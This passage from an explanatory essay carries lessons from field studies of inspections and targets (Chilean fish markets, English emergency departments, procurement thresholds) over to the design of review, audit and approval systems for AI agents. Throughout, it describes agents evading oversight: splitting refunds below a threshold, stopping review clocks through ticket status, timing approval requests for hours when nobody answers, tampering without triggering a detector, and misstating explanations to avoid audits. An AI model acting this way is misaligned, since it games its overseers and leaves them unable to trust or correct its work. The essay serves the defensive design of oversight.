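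Inspections reduced open sales of fresh hake by 18 percentage points relative to markets with neither inspections nor a consumer campaign. When the researchers also counted hake that vendors concealed or passed off as legal, the reduction was 13 points and not statistically significant.

The results depended on the schedule. The table gives the change in the share of stalls selling hake in any form, and what Sernapesca spent for each fish saved:

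| Strategy | Change in share of stalls selling hake | Cost per hake saved |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable inspections | −6 points (not significant) | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable inspections | −19 points | $4.51 |
| Two inspections a week | −7 points (not significant) | $17.79 |
| One inspection a week | −16 points (weak evidence) | $4.13 |
| Informing consumers | −13 points (weak evidence) | $4.98 |

The trial found a statistically significant difference between predictable and unpredictable inspections but not between one and two visits a week, so it gives much better evidence for varying the schedule than for inspecting less often. The inspectors did not follow the plan exactly. Circuits with unpredictable schedules received about 2.7 visits on average and those with predictable schedules about 2.4, which may account for a little of the difference between them.

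Predictable visits probably worked badly because vendors could sell hake elsewhere in their circuit. In the second half of the month, vendors sold less hake if the earlier inspections had covered several of their markets than if all the inspections had been in one market. This comparison is weaker than the main one because Sernapesca chose which markets to visit within each circuit.

### What vendors learned from being inspected

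Vendors who kept selling hake mainly either hid it or put it on ice and said it dated from August, before the ban. Inspectors tended to be lenient about supposedly frozen hake, although the ban covered that too. After inspections began, 3.2% of vendors in inspected circuits sold hidden hake and 7.2% sold "frozen" hake. The shoppers found neither in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometres from an inspected one. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas used one of these defences.

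*Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018), an earlier version of the study, found that hiding was about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable inspections as under any other combination of frequency and predictability. The figure excludes "frozen" hake and is based on a small number of stalls, since hiding was rare. The number of visits alone does not explain the difference, because circuits with frequent, predictable schedules received fewer visits on average (3.47) than those with frequent, unpredictable ones (5.00).

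Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain these responses with a model in which a vendor compares three options:

value of selling openly = v − p × F

value of selling with concealment = v − p × F × (1 − g) − c

value of not selling = 0

Here v is the profit from selling hake, F is the fine, p is the vendor's estimate of the chance of an inspection, g is the chance that concealment works, and c is what concealment costs the vendor. Suppose the profit is 1, the fine is 18 and concealment costs 0.1. A vendor who thinks there is a 5% chance of an inspection sells openly, because the expected profit is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. A few visits might raise the estimate to 10%, which lowers the expected profit from selling openly to −0.8. If the vendor does not yet know how to conceal the fish, the best choice is to stop selling hake.

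But visits also show vendors what inspectors look for and what they let pass. If concealment now works 70% of the time, selling with concealment is worth 1 − 18 × 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.36, so the vendor starts selling again. Each inspection therefore deters the vendor by raising p, but it also raises g because the vendor learns how to conceal better.

Inspections can still deter vendors eventually. If a vendor comes to expect an inspection 20% of the time, even selling with concealment is worth −0.18. In the researchers' simulations, frequent inspections work better at first, then worse for a while as vendors learn, and better again in the long run. The trial lasted only a month, so it cannot show whether frequent inspections would eventually have worked better in practice.

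### Changing what customers want

The trial also tested a consumer campaign, in which Sernapesca sent letters, handed out flyers and put up posters about the ban in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. The campaign reduced hake sales about as much as inspections did on average, at a lower cost per fish ($4.98 compared with $6.05). Unpredictable inspections cost slightly less than the campaign. These costs are approximate because the researchers had to estimate the number of fish, as the shoppers could see whether a stall sold hake but not how much.

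Where the agency ran only the campaign, vendors did not hide or "freeze" any hake. In the model, the campaign lowers v, the profit from selling, whether or not an inspector comes. A vendor gains nothing by hiding fish from an inspector if customers no longer want it. Adding inspections to the campaign did not noticeably reduce sales further.

According to J-PAL's *Information and enforcement to reduce overfishing*, Sernapesca later expanded the consumer campaigns. It also made its inspections less predictable and concentrated them on the markets with the least compliance.

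### The four-hour target in English hospitals

Since 2004, emergency departments in England have had a target to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all patients (98% until 2010 and 95% after that) within four hours of arrival. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient over the limit, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient. Managers of hospitals that repeatedly missed the target risked losing their jobs, and many departments installed software that alerted doctors when a patient was approaching the four-hour limit.

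Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits to English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The number of patients leaving rose sharply just before the four-hour mark. Economists call this kind of clustering near a limit "bunching".

To measure the effect of the target, the researchers had to estimate how long patients would have stayed without it. They had no reliable records from before 2004 and no comparable hospitals without a target, so they used the shape of the data itself:

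1. They counted how many visits ended in each ten-minute interval.
2. They fitted a smooth curve to these counts, leaving out the stretch from 180 to 400 minutes, where the target could have changed the length of a visit.
3. They used the curve to fill in that stretch. The upper end of 400 minutes comes from a requirement that the extra departures before four hours match the missing ones afterwards.

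The gap between the curve and the real counts is the estimated effect. The target shortened visits by an average of 21 minutes, or 8%, for the patients it affected. Those who would otherwise have stayed beyond four hours left 59 minutes sooner on average.

The method assumes the target did not affect visits outside the excluded stretch. This would be wrong if, for example, doctors had made patients with minor injuries wait so they could attend to people close to the limit. Gruber and colleagues found no sign of this among patients who would normally leave within three hours. The estimate also takes staffing and software as given, so it measures the short-run effect of the incentive and leaves out anything the hospitals gained by reorganising to meet the target.

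### Which changes were gaming

The same spike would appear whether a hospital met the target by treating patients faster, recording a false time, or making a decision mainly to stop the clock.

False times seem to have been rare. If staff record times honestly, every last digit should appear about equally often in the lengths of visits in minutes. Departures from this pattern suggested that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of records. The check would miss false times spread evenly over the digits, but other evidence also suggests that falsification was rare. In 2011–12, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, and a hospital willing to falsify its records could easily have made up such a small shortfall.

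Admissions are a clearer case of gaming, because admitting a patient to a ward stops the clock. Patients who left just before four hours were unusually likely to be admitted, but this alone proves little. The target moved some patients from later to earlier departures, and patients with long stays tend to be sicker. Gruber and colleagues therefore separated two effects:

observed rate = rate without the target + composition effect + distortion effect

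The composition effect comes from having different patients in the group, and the distortion effect comes from treating the same patients differently. Suppose that, without a target, 80 patients would leave during the fourth hour and doctors would admit 30% of them. The target brings 20 more patients' departures forward into that hour, and doctors would have admitted half of these patients anyway. The expected admission rate for all 100 is then (80 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.5) / 100 = 34%. If doctors actually admit 40%, the 6-point difference is the distortion effect.

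The calculation works only if the patients whom staff moved forward resemble the other patients with long stays. The researchers tested this assumption by applying the calculation to patients' ages, which no hospital decision can change. They found no distortion, as expected if the assumption holds.

The target did distort admissions, leading doctors to admit more patients and send fewer home. The additional patients received almost no further treatment on the wards, which suggests that many of these admissions were placeholders. The extra admissions still raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5%. An agent that sets a ticket to "waiting for customer" to stop a clock similarly changes the status without changing the work.

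Doctors also changed which patients they saw first. When many patients were close to the four-hour target, new arrivals who were likely to need a long stay waited longer.

### Whether patients benefited anyway

Despite the placeholder admissions, the target appears to have saved lives. Gruber and colleagues estimate that it reduced deaths within 30 days by 14% among the patients it affected. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, the share of these patients who died within a year fell from 9% to 8.7%, which meant about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. The cost per year of healthy life gained was broadly in line with what the NHS normally accepts.

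The extra admissions, rather than the shorter waits, might explain the fall in deaths, so the researchers compared groups of patients for whom the target had different effects. The target's effect on waiting times differed between more and less severe cases, while its effect on admissions was similar. Its effect on admissions differed depending on whether the wards were full, while its effect on waiting times was similar. The reduction in deaths varied with severity but not with crowding, which suggests that shorter waits caused it. Writing on VoxEU, the researchers describe this evidence as strongly suggestive but not causal.

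Gaming and real improvement can therefore happen together, and a spike before a deadline does not show which had the larger effect. The hospital target measured something that mattered in itself, because faster treatment helps many emergency patients. A deadline for closing support tickets does this only as far as customers benefit from a fast reply, and a ticket closed on time with the wrong answer may be worse than one closed late.

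### Contracts just below a threshold

Government procurement has a close equivalent of a monitoring threshold. Officials often have to open a contract to competition if its value exceeds a certain limit. They have more freedom to choose a supplier below that limit, so an official who prefers to avoid competition has an incentive to keep the contract's value just under it.

Researchers can look for this with the method from the hospital study. Suppose the limit is €100,000, and a smooth curve through the other contract values predicts 200 contracts in the €10,000 below the limit and 180 in the €10,000 above it. If the records show 290 below and 90 above, that is 90 more than predicted below the limit and 90 fewer above it. In that case, about 31% of the contracts just below the limit (90 of 290) would have been above it without the rule.

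If the records instead showed 290 contracts below the limit and 140 above, only 40 would be missing just above the limit, so the other 50 extra contracts below it must have come from somewhere else. Officials may have divided some larger projects into parts, as the support agent does when it makes two refunds of 150 euros instead of one of 300.

Bunching alone does not show wrongdoing. An official may have trimmed a project to save the expense of a formal competition, and people's preference for round numbers can create a cluster even where no rule applies. Comparing periods before and after a change in the limit helps to rule out round numbers, because only a cluster caused by the rule should move with the limit.

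Analysts can use prices and suppliers to judge whether the public lost anything, but they need to make the same correction as for hospital admissions. If contracts just below the limit are unusually expensive for what they provide, or go unusually often to the same few firms, the lack of competition could be the reason. But the contracts that officials moved might also have been of a kind that is always expensive and has few suppliers. An analyst would have to estimate the prices and suppliers those contracts would have had above the limit, and attribute only the remaining difference to the lack of competition. Even then, a higher price might buy something useful, such as a supplier the official knows to be reliable.

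### What carries over to AI agents

The methods from these studies apply to AI agents better than the effect sizes do. A company can look for bunching in its agent's refunds just as an economist would in public contracts. It can also run the same model on similar tickets with different thresholds and compare the results directly, whereas Gruber and colleagues had to estimate from a curve what would have happened otherwise.

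Changing a threshold could also show whether an agent is responding to the current rule or following a learned habit, a distinction that is hard to make in people. Suppose an agent makes many refunds just below a threshold of 200 euros, and the company raises the threshold to 300 and tells the agent. If the refunds then cluster just below 300, the agent is responding to the new rule. If they still cluster just below 200, the agent has probably learned a habit from training under the old threshold. An official who understood the rule would probably adjust at once.

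People can also respond to an inspection they have only heard about. In the Chilean trial, about 4% of vendors in uninspected markets near inspected ones hid or "froze" their hake, compared with none farther away. The nearby vendors may have heard about the inspections from other vendors. A model with fixed weights does not learn lasting lessons from other agents this way. But once training has reinforced a response, every copy of the model has it, whereas each vendor has to learn it separately.

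Fines and dismissals worked in these studies because vendors needed the money and managers wanted to keep their jobs. A trained model's behaviour depends on what its training rewarded, so fining the company that sells it has no effect until the company retrains or replaces it. But models also learn a good deal about rules and graders from their training text, and the experiments with OpenAI's o3 showed that beliefs about a grader can change behaviour. An agent might therefore respond to an announced inspection even if its training never rewarded that response, but neither field study can show how strongly.

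The hospital results also depend on doctors still caring, under time pressure, whether their patients lived. Gruber and colleagues argue that this limited how far hospitals would go to meet the target. An AI agent may lack a similar concern, and would lack one if its training rewarded only closing tickets on time. The fall in deaths is therefore weak evidence that a deadline would improve an agent's work, unless its training also rewarded solving the customer's problem.

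The Chilean finding on frequent inspections applies only partly to training. More reviews give a learner more accurate information about its work, which helps when the reviewer judges correctly. But when the reviewer regularly overlooks the same fault, more reviews also give training more chances to reinforce it. Inspected circuits averaged about 2.5 visits in the month, and many vendors who kept selling still found the inspectors' weak point. Training may score an agent's work many thousands of times, so a weakness in the reviewer could matter more there than in a fish market. In one small example, a REALab agent trained against a tampering detector learned to tamper without triggering it.

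## Designing the timing of feedback

A company cannot review everything its agents do, so it has to decide when to review their work and how far they can predict or change the timing. In Chilean fish markets, unpredictable inspections cut illegal sales about three times as much as predictable ones. In economic theory, though, surprise is not always better; that depends on what the company wants from an inspection and how long bad work leaves traces.

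### When random checks are cheaper

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality is either high or low. Quality changes at random moments, which arrive at rate λ, and is more likely to be high afterwards if the firm is making an effort. Effort costs the firm k per unit of time. The firm's income depends on its reputation, which is the public's belief about its quality. An inspection makes the true quality public, but there are no fines. The regulator pays for each inspection, commits to an inspection policy in advance, and wants the firm to make a full effort at all times.

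Effort today pays off only if the resulting quality lasts until the next inspection, and the firm also discounts later income at rate r. If T is the time until the next inspection, the firm makes a full effort only if, at every moment,

average of e^(−(r + λ)T) ≥ q, where q = k(r + λ)/λ

Suppose r + λ is 0.1 per day and q is 0.5. With a fixed interval, the firm has the least reason to make an effort just after an inspection, so the interval must be short enough to motivate it then. The longest interval that works is 6.9 days, or about 53 inspections a year. By day 5 the incentive is much stronger than it needs to be, and the regulator gains nothing from the excess. If the regulator inspects at random at a constant rate, the incentive is the same every day. A rate of 0.1 per day is just enough, which averages one inspection every ten days, or about 37 a year.

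Fixed dates become attractive when the regulator also values the information from inspections, for example because parents use the reports to choose a school. Quality barely changes in the day after an inspection, so inspecting again that soon would reveal little. The best policy therefore starts with a quiet period without inspections. The regulator then inspects some firms at once and the rest at random times, at a constant rate. With a quiet period of three days in the example, it would inspect 35% of firms on day 3, and the average interval between inspections would be 9.5 days. If information matters enough, the quiet period grows until every inspection takes place on a fixed date.

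A company that wants to know whether a new version of its agent is good enough should test it at release, since a model with fixed weights changes little until the next release. Checks meant to discourage careless work should come at random times.

### When fixed dates work better

Surprise loses its advantage in some settings where bad work leaves lasting evidence. Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, cite a result by Ball and Knoepfle about an agent whose project ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. Work makes breakthroughs more likely, and shirking makes breakdowns more likely. The agent keeps earning something until the project ends, and its employer ends the project if an inspection uncovers past shirking. If inspections always uncover past shirking, fixed intervals are cheapest for work that mainly produces breakthroughs, such as research, while random inspections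 at a constant rate are cheapest for work that mainly prevents breakdowns, such as guarding a plant.

Whether an agent works or shirks affects how long its project is likely to last, and so how much a distant punishment matters to the agent. Suppose only a breakthrough ends the project. A working agent achieves one at a rate of 10% a day, a shirking agent never does, and both the agent and the employer discount the future at 1% a day. The employer pays for an inspection only if the project is still running, so if the agent works, the weight of that cost falls by about 11% for each day the inspection is delayed. A shirker's project never ends by itself, so the weight of the punishment falls by only 1% a day.

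| | Inspection on day 10 | Equal chance of day 5 or day 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight falling at 11% a day | 0.333 | 0.385 |
| Weight falling at 1% a day | 0.905 | 0.906 |

Spreading the inspection over two dates raises the employer's expected cost by 16% and the deterrent by only 0.1%, so a fixed date is better.

Suppose instead that shirking causes a breakdown at a rate of 10% a day, while a working agent's project never ends. The two rows then swap, and spreading the dates increases the deterrent by 16% and the cost by 0.1%, so the employer benefits from spreading them. But the employer can't spread them too far, because an agent that gets past day 5 without an inspection knows that none will come until day 15. Inspecting at a constant rate avoids this problem because the agent always faces the same risk of inspection.

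If the agent's conduct doesn't affect how long the project lasts, the two policies cost the same. But in the model by Varas and colleagues, random inspections always provide incentives more cheaply. The results differ because their firm can slack and still have high quality by the next inspection, whereas here the evidence of shirking is permanent. When that evidence can disappear quickly, random inspections are better, because an agent who knows the inspection date can behave badly for weeks and remove the evidence just beforehand.

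Companies can influence which of these cases applies to their agents. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a system that stores every action in a log that agents can add to but cannot read or change. A reviewer who reads the whole log on Friday will find a bad refund from Monday, even if the agent knew the review date, but one who reads only Friday's entries will miss it. Random checks suit support work, which consists mostly of avoiding harm, while an agent searching for a mathematical proof might do better with fixed milestones. This applies to a trained model only if its reward, like the agent's income here, depends on the work continuing.

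### Making it worthwhile to admit a failure

In Achim and Knoepfle's model, the agent knows whether it is complying with a rule but the inspector does not, and even full effort cannot prevent every lapse. While the agent reports compliance, it pays nothing, but the inspector checks at fixed intervals and imposes the maximum penalty for a hidden lapse. An agent that admits a lapse pays a one-off fine and then a steady charge until it complies again. Inspections stop during that time because there is nothing left to discover. The US Environmental Protection Agency has a similar programme for firms that report their own violations.

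The one-off fine for admitting a lapse starts low after each inspection and rises until the next. Suppose a hidden lapse has a 5% chance each day of ending by itself, and the penalty for being caught is 100. With 25 days to go, the lapse has a 28% chance of lasting until the inspection, so the expected penalty for hiding it is 28. With two days to go, the expected penalty is 90. An agent will therefore admit a lapse 25 days before the inspection only if the fine is below 28. If the fine then rises by about 5% a day, the agent gains nothing by waiting another day in the hope that the lapse will end.

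A company could apply this to its support agent by giving a small penalty for a mistake that the agent flags and a large one for a mistake that a reviewer finds. If reviewers find 30% of hidden mistakes and the penalty for each one they find is 10, the average penalty for hiding a mistake is 3, so the penalty for flagging one has to be below 3. But if the effort of careful work is as bad for the agent as a penalty of 4, the agent does better to be careless and flag the resulting mistake. The company therefore has to raise the detection rate as well. At 50%, the average penalty for hiding a mistake is 5, and a penalty of 4.5 for flagging makes careful work the agent's best choice and flagging its second best.

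Many review systems instead check most closely whatever the agent reports. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the effects of this. A language model answers a question and states how much each part of the question influenced its answer. A verifier changes some of these parts, a few times each, and counts how often the answer changes. The model loses points for any gap between the influence it stated and this count.

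With only three trials, the count is noisy, so even an honest statement usually loses points when the verifier checks it. If the verifier checks parts in proportion to their stated importance, the model can avoid the loss by calling parts unimportant. A simulated agent that maximised its score did this for 37% of the parts. When the verifier assigned 10% of its checks without regard to the statements, without increasing the total number of checks, about 98% of the agent's statements were truthful.

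Zhang and colleagues also tested five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. When the prompt listed the payoff of each possible statement, the models nearly always understated under the first rule and told the truth when checks did not depend on their statements. When the prompt described only the audit rule, the models had to work out the incentive themselves, and they adapted much less.

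### Keeping the promise to inspect

Random inspections are useful only if the inspector carries them out, and an inspector who expects the agent to comply has a reason to skip them, since each one costs money and reveals nothing new. Achim and Knoepfle show that an inspector who cannot commit to a random schedule gains nothing from one, because the agent cannot tell whether the inspector postponed an inspection or the schedule did not call for one. With fixed dates, the agent would notice a missed inspection at once. If the inspector can commit, random inspections are cheaper than fixed ones, and the savings are greatest when compliance changes quickly, because fixed inspections would then have to be almost continuous.

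One way to commit is to separate the people who schedule inspections from those who carry them out, as German banking supervision does. Another is to inspect a fixed share of many firms and publish the records. A company with a ticket queue can more easily have a program draw the tickets for review and log every draw.

The company also needs enough reviewers. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which a firm does not know whether its inspector is able to carry out audits. After enough missed audits, the firm expects few in future, even if the inspector is trying as hard as possible. If a review team announces that it will review a 10% sample but reviews only 2%, its later efforts may deter less than they otherwise would.

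Automated reviewers can have the same problem when they are trained too. In Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, a solver produces answers and an auditor decides which to check. The auditor earns a reward for catching a bad answer, but pays for each check and for false alarms. At the point where neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone,

audit rate = solver's gain from a bad answer / (reward for a good answer − reward for a caught bad one)

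If the gain is 1 and the difference between the rewards is 4, the auditor checks 25% of answers. If the designer increases the difference to 10, the auditor checks only 10%. A heavier penalty therefore reduces auditing but doesn't change the solver's share of good answers, which depends only on the auditor's rewards.

This balance is unstable, so Agarwal and colleagues adjusted both sets of rewards during training. With a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, their method reduced confident wrong answers on programming problems by up to 52% compared with the best alternative they tried. A simpler safeguard is to fix a minimum audit rate that the auditor's training cannot change.

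### Audit schedules in a simulated test

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) compares audit schedules in a simulation inspired by European rules for online platforms. A firm reports a measurement about 1,000 people in each of 12 rounds, and an auditor checks some of the reports against the truth. The table covers a firm that overstates its results by 5 percentage points, with rounds numbered from 0. Exposure is the total misreporting in unaudited rounds, so eight such rounds give 8 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 400.

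| Audit policy | Detected in round (dates unknown to the firm's reporting rule) | Exposure | Detected when the firm is honest only on known audit dates | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5.0 | 550 | Never | 550 |
| Every third round | 2.0 | 400 | Never | 400 |
| Four random rounds | 1.3 | 400 | Never | 400 |
| Two audits, then every round after a suspicious result | 4.0 | 200 | Never | 500 |

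Choosing the dates at random did nothing to stop a firm that knew them. When the auditor kept the random dates secret, it detected the firm in every run, even when the firm guessed some dates and reported honestly on those. Guessing delayed detection only from an average of round 1.3 to round 2.1.

Adding audits after a suspicious result halved the exposure for a firm that overstated in every round. A firm that knew the two initial audit dates never triggered the extra audits, and with only two audits its exposure was higher than under the regular schedule. Frequent audits also failed when a report was based on so few cases that the error fell within the statistical margin. Requiring a minimum sample size solved that problem, but it would also flag honest reports about small groups.

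The benchmark measures how well fixed reporting rules perform against fixed audit rules. Because the data are artificial and nothing in the benchmark learns or has anything to gain, it cannot show how often real firms or AI agents would behave this way.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes predictable audits as "equivalent to no audit for a gaming agent". This is true if the agent can pass by behaving well only on the day of the audit, but it is too strong if the audit covers a complete record of the agent's earlier work.

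A secret schedule also needs a real source of randomness, and language models are a poor one. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) told four models to send about 1% of customer requests to human review at random. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol chose a reasonable number of requests, 17 of 1,008, but all 17 had identification numbers in the lowest 1% of the range. Anyone who controlled those numbers could have avoided review. In an earlier batch of the same size, the other three models each chose between zero and four requests. When the prompt included a random number for each request, all four models followed it almost perfectly. Ezaki and colleagues recommend generating the random numbers in trusted code.

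### Redesigning the ticket queue

The company can keep the agent from controlling the review date by scheduling the review from the day the customer's request arrives, instead of the day the agent closes the ticket. If a reviewer looks at every ticket on day 7, whether it is open, closed or waiting for the customer, the agent cannot change the date by changing the ticket's status. This rule also sets the firm limit on delay that Overman and Bayati's guarantee requires.

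The drawback is that reviewers have to judge unfinished work, including whether the agent had a good reason to be waiting. The rule also fails if the agent can restart the clock by opening a second ticket for the same problem, so follow-up tickets should keep the original date. The agent may also rush to finish by day 7, much as English hospitals admitted patients just before the four-hour target. Some mistakes come to light later, so if a bank statement reveals a missing refund only after 30 days, the company needs another check after that.

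If the company has too many tickets to review them all, it can review a random sample of the open ones each day, so that a ticket is more likely to be reviewed the longer it stays open. If the sample is 5% of open tickets, a ticket left open has a 79% chance of being reviewed within 30 days and a 99% chance within 90.

Sampling also works when the agent's episode ends before a scheduled review. In the earlier ticket example, with a penalty of 10 and a discount factor of 0.99, making the repair lowered the agent's return by 4, while postponing the review past the end of the episode lowered it by only 0.2. With a 5% chance of review at every step, postponing lowers the expected return by about 8.5, so the agent does better to make the repair. A chance of just under 1% per step would be enough.

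Sampling takes reviewers' time. At a daily rate of 5%, 200 open tickets require ten reviews a day. Sampling fails if the agent can avoid it by closing the ticket, so the company has to sample closed tickets too. It also fails if reviewers cannot recognise a mistake in a half-finished ticket.

### Charging interest on late penalties

Another remedy leaves the review date alone and makes the penalty grow while the agent waits. To cancel the effect of discounting, the penalty has to be divided by the discount factor for each step of delay:

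penalty at step t = original penalty × γ^−(t − original step)

With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 10 due at step 5 grows to 10 × 0.99^−95 = 25.98 if postponed to step 100. Discounted back to the start, it is worth 25.98 × 0.99^100 = 9.51, the same as if it had arrived at step 5. Postponing now lowers the agent's return by 9.71 in total, including the 0.2, so the agent makes the repair, which lowers it by 4.

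The rising fine in Achim and Knoepfle's model is the closest match to this rule, and it also grows fast enough to remove any benefit from waiting. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of interest on AI agents.

Adding interest to a delayed penalty doesn't work if the episode ends before the penalty arrives. If the episode ends at step 80, a penalty at step 100 is outside the return, so raising it from 10 to 25.98 has no effect. When the end is uncertain, the designer can compensate by raising the penalty further. If a review at step 20 has only a 40% chance of falling within the episode, the penalty has to be 10 × 0.99^−15 / 0.4 = 29.07. If the chance is zero, no penalty is large enough, so the training process has to keep the episode open until the review or penalize unreviewed tickets when the episode ends.

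The rule has other weaknesses:

- For an impatient agent, the penalty becomes absurdly large. At γ = 0.9, the penalty of 10 grows to about 222,000 by step 100. Training systems often limit the size of rewards, and a limit of 10 would cancel the interest completely.
- The penalty also grows when the customer causes the delay, which gives the agent a reason to close tickets before it has the facts.
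- If only penalties earn interest, the agent still gains by rushing work that it expects to earn praise.

Applying interest to praise as well would correct the last problem, but it would also undo the discounting. Training without a discount factor is easier where it is stable, and it has the same weakness when episodes end early.

### Redesigning the approval gate

A company can limit the agent's influence over approval requests by deciding in advance which actions need approval, according to how likely they are to go wrong and whether anyone could undo them. A review is worthwhile if

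chance of an error × harm that nobody can undo × chance that the reviewer catches it > cost of the review

Suppose a command has a 2% chance of being a mistake, the reviewer catches half of all mistakes, and a review is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 1 unit of harm on average. Mistakenly deleting a file that has a backup might do 5 units of harm. A review would prevent 0.05 units on average, so the command should run without one. Mistakenly deleting the only copy of a customer database might do 10,000 units of harm. A review would then prevent 100 units on average, so the command should wait for one.

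Fixed rules about types of action are safer here than the agent's own account of the risk. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* starts from a single rule, to audit every action that can change something or send information out, though a language model does the auditing instead of a person. Any such rule fails when it misclassifies an action. A deletion may be reversible for 30 days and permanent afterwards, and nobody can recall a sent email.

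The gate also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. Suppose a reviewer would reject 60% of requests of a certain kind, and answers 90% of them during the day but only 10% at night. The agent's chance of getting its way depends on what silence means:

| | Request made by day | Request made at night |
|---|---|---|
| Silence means yes | 46% | 94% |
| Silence means no | 36% | 4% |

If an unanswered request counts as approved, an agent that scores better when its actions go through has a strong incentive to ask at night, when no one is likely to answer. If an unanswered request counts as denied, the agent does best to ask when someone is there.

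This default causes idle time, and users who get tired of waiting may switch the gate off. It also fails when doing nothing is dangerous, for example when the agent asks to stop a program that is overwriting customer records. The company should choose a safe action for such cases beforehand and let the agent take it without an answer. The default is also vulnerable to repeated requests. If a hurried reviewer wrongly approves a request 5% of the time, an agent that asks ten times will get approval in about 40% of cases. Reviewers should therefore see the earlier refusal alongside any repeated request.

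Finally, the company can limit the number of requests to what its reviewers can handle. If they can review 25 requests a day properly, they should receive the 25 riskiest. Some dangerous actions will then rank too low for review. A limit also gives an agent a new way to influence timing, because it could use up the limit on trivial requests in the morning. Once the limit is reached, any other action that needs approval should wait until the next day, and the company should reserve part of the limit for the most serious cases.

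A supervisor can inspect an agent at intervals instead of waiting for requests. *Cadence* (2026) describes a system that inspects coding agents after a set number of steps. The interval grows, up to a maximum, if an agent needs only light advice, and returns to its starting value if the agent is going badly wrong. This saves the supervisor's attention for agents in trouble, but an agent that could count its steps would know when to expect the next inspection. Drawing each interval at random around the same average would make inspections harder to predict.

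### Redesigning the monitoring threshold

To stop the agent from splitting a refund to stay below the 200-euro threshold, the company can add up payments to the same customer for the same problem. A running total that shrinks by 5% a day works better than one that resets every month, because the agent can't wait for a date when the total returns to zero. After a first payment of 150 euros, the agent would have to wait 22 days before it could pay another 150 euros and keep the total below the threshold.

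Cumulative totals require the company to link payments correctly, and they fail when one customer has several accounts. They also send more honest work to review, since some customers have several genuine problems in a month.

Random checks below the threshold cover what the totals miss. They remove the agent's gain from a bad refund if

share checked > agent's gain / (penalty × chance that the reviewer notices)

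With a gain of 1, a penalty of 10 and a reviewer who notices half of all bad refunds, the company has to check more than 20% of small refunds, which may be too expensive. A 5% sample still makes splitting less attractive, because a reviewer has a 9.75% chance of seeing at least one of two payments. The sample also gives the company an unbiased estimate of how many small refunds are wrong.

The 10% minimum in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues supports this approach, but the right share will differ in other settings.

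Companies often relax a threshold when an agent has a good record, which gives the agent a reason to build up that record before its bad tickets come to light. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) analyses a similar problem, in which an agent may misreport now to get better terms later. Its solution is to delay the use of each report until the effect on later terms is worth very little to the agent. At γ = 0.9, for example, better terms worth 10 are worth only 0.05 if they come 50 rounds later. The result is a mathematical proof, not an experiment. A company could likewise relax a threshold only after reviewers have seen all of a month's tickets. It should not delay penalties, because delay would also weaken their effect on the agent.

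### Changing the process or changing the agent

All these rules change the process around the agent. They catch more mistakes and stop more bad actions, but a deployed model learns nothing lasting from them unless the company retrains it on the results. The model may still respond to a rule in its instructions. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* proposes adding a short statement of the agent's pay and authority to each task, and the models Zhang and colleagues tested did respond to stated payoffs.

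Training can instead produce an agent that has less to gain from the old process. Decoupled approval should work best with a fixed review date, which stops the agent from holding back complaints while letting other feedback through.

Neutrality training is more useful for stops than for reviews. An operator may need to stop an agent at any moment, so setting a fixed date cannot replace the training. For reviews, a fixed date is simpler and does not require the agent to choose short runs as often as long ones.

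Fine-tuned escalation can help with actions that fixed rules classify badly. But the trained model made up an estimate of its own accuracy when it had no hint, so a company should not rely on it for actions that nobody can undo. The company could use fixed rules for those actions and let the agent decide when to ask about the rest.

The evidence for these measures is uneven:

| Measure | Evidence from AI agents | Other support |
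|---|---|---|
| Review clock from intake | None known | Theory of incentives |
| Random checks that the agent cannot influence | Language models with stated payoffs | Inspection theory and the Chilean trial |
| Interest on late penalties | None known | Arithmetic and a related inspection model |
| Review by risk, within reviewers' capacity | Coding-agent actions with a simulated reviewer | Some data on reviewers' attention |
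| Silence means no | None known | Reasoning about incentives |
| Cumulative totals | None known | Reasoning from split public contracts |
| Decoupled approval | Agents in a simulated 3D world | A proof under limited conditions |
| Neutrality about stopping | Small grids and multiple-choice questions | A proof for the reward function |
| Fine-tuned escalation | One small language model | A cost rule |

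A company could easily test the effect of review timing by training two copies of the same agent, one reviewed seven days after it closes a ticket and the other seven days after the ticket arrives. The company could then compare how long tickets stay open and how many customers return with the same problem within 60 days. If the first copy left more of its poorly handled tickets open, but both copies treated well-handled tickets alike, the review timing would be the likely cause.
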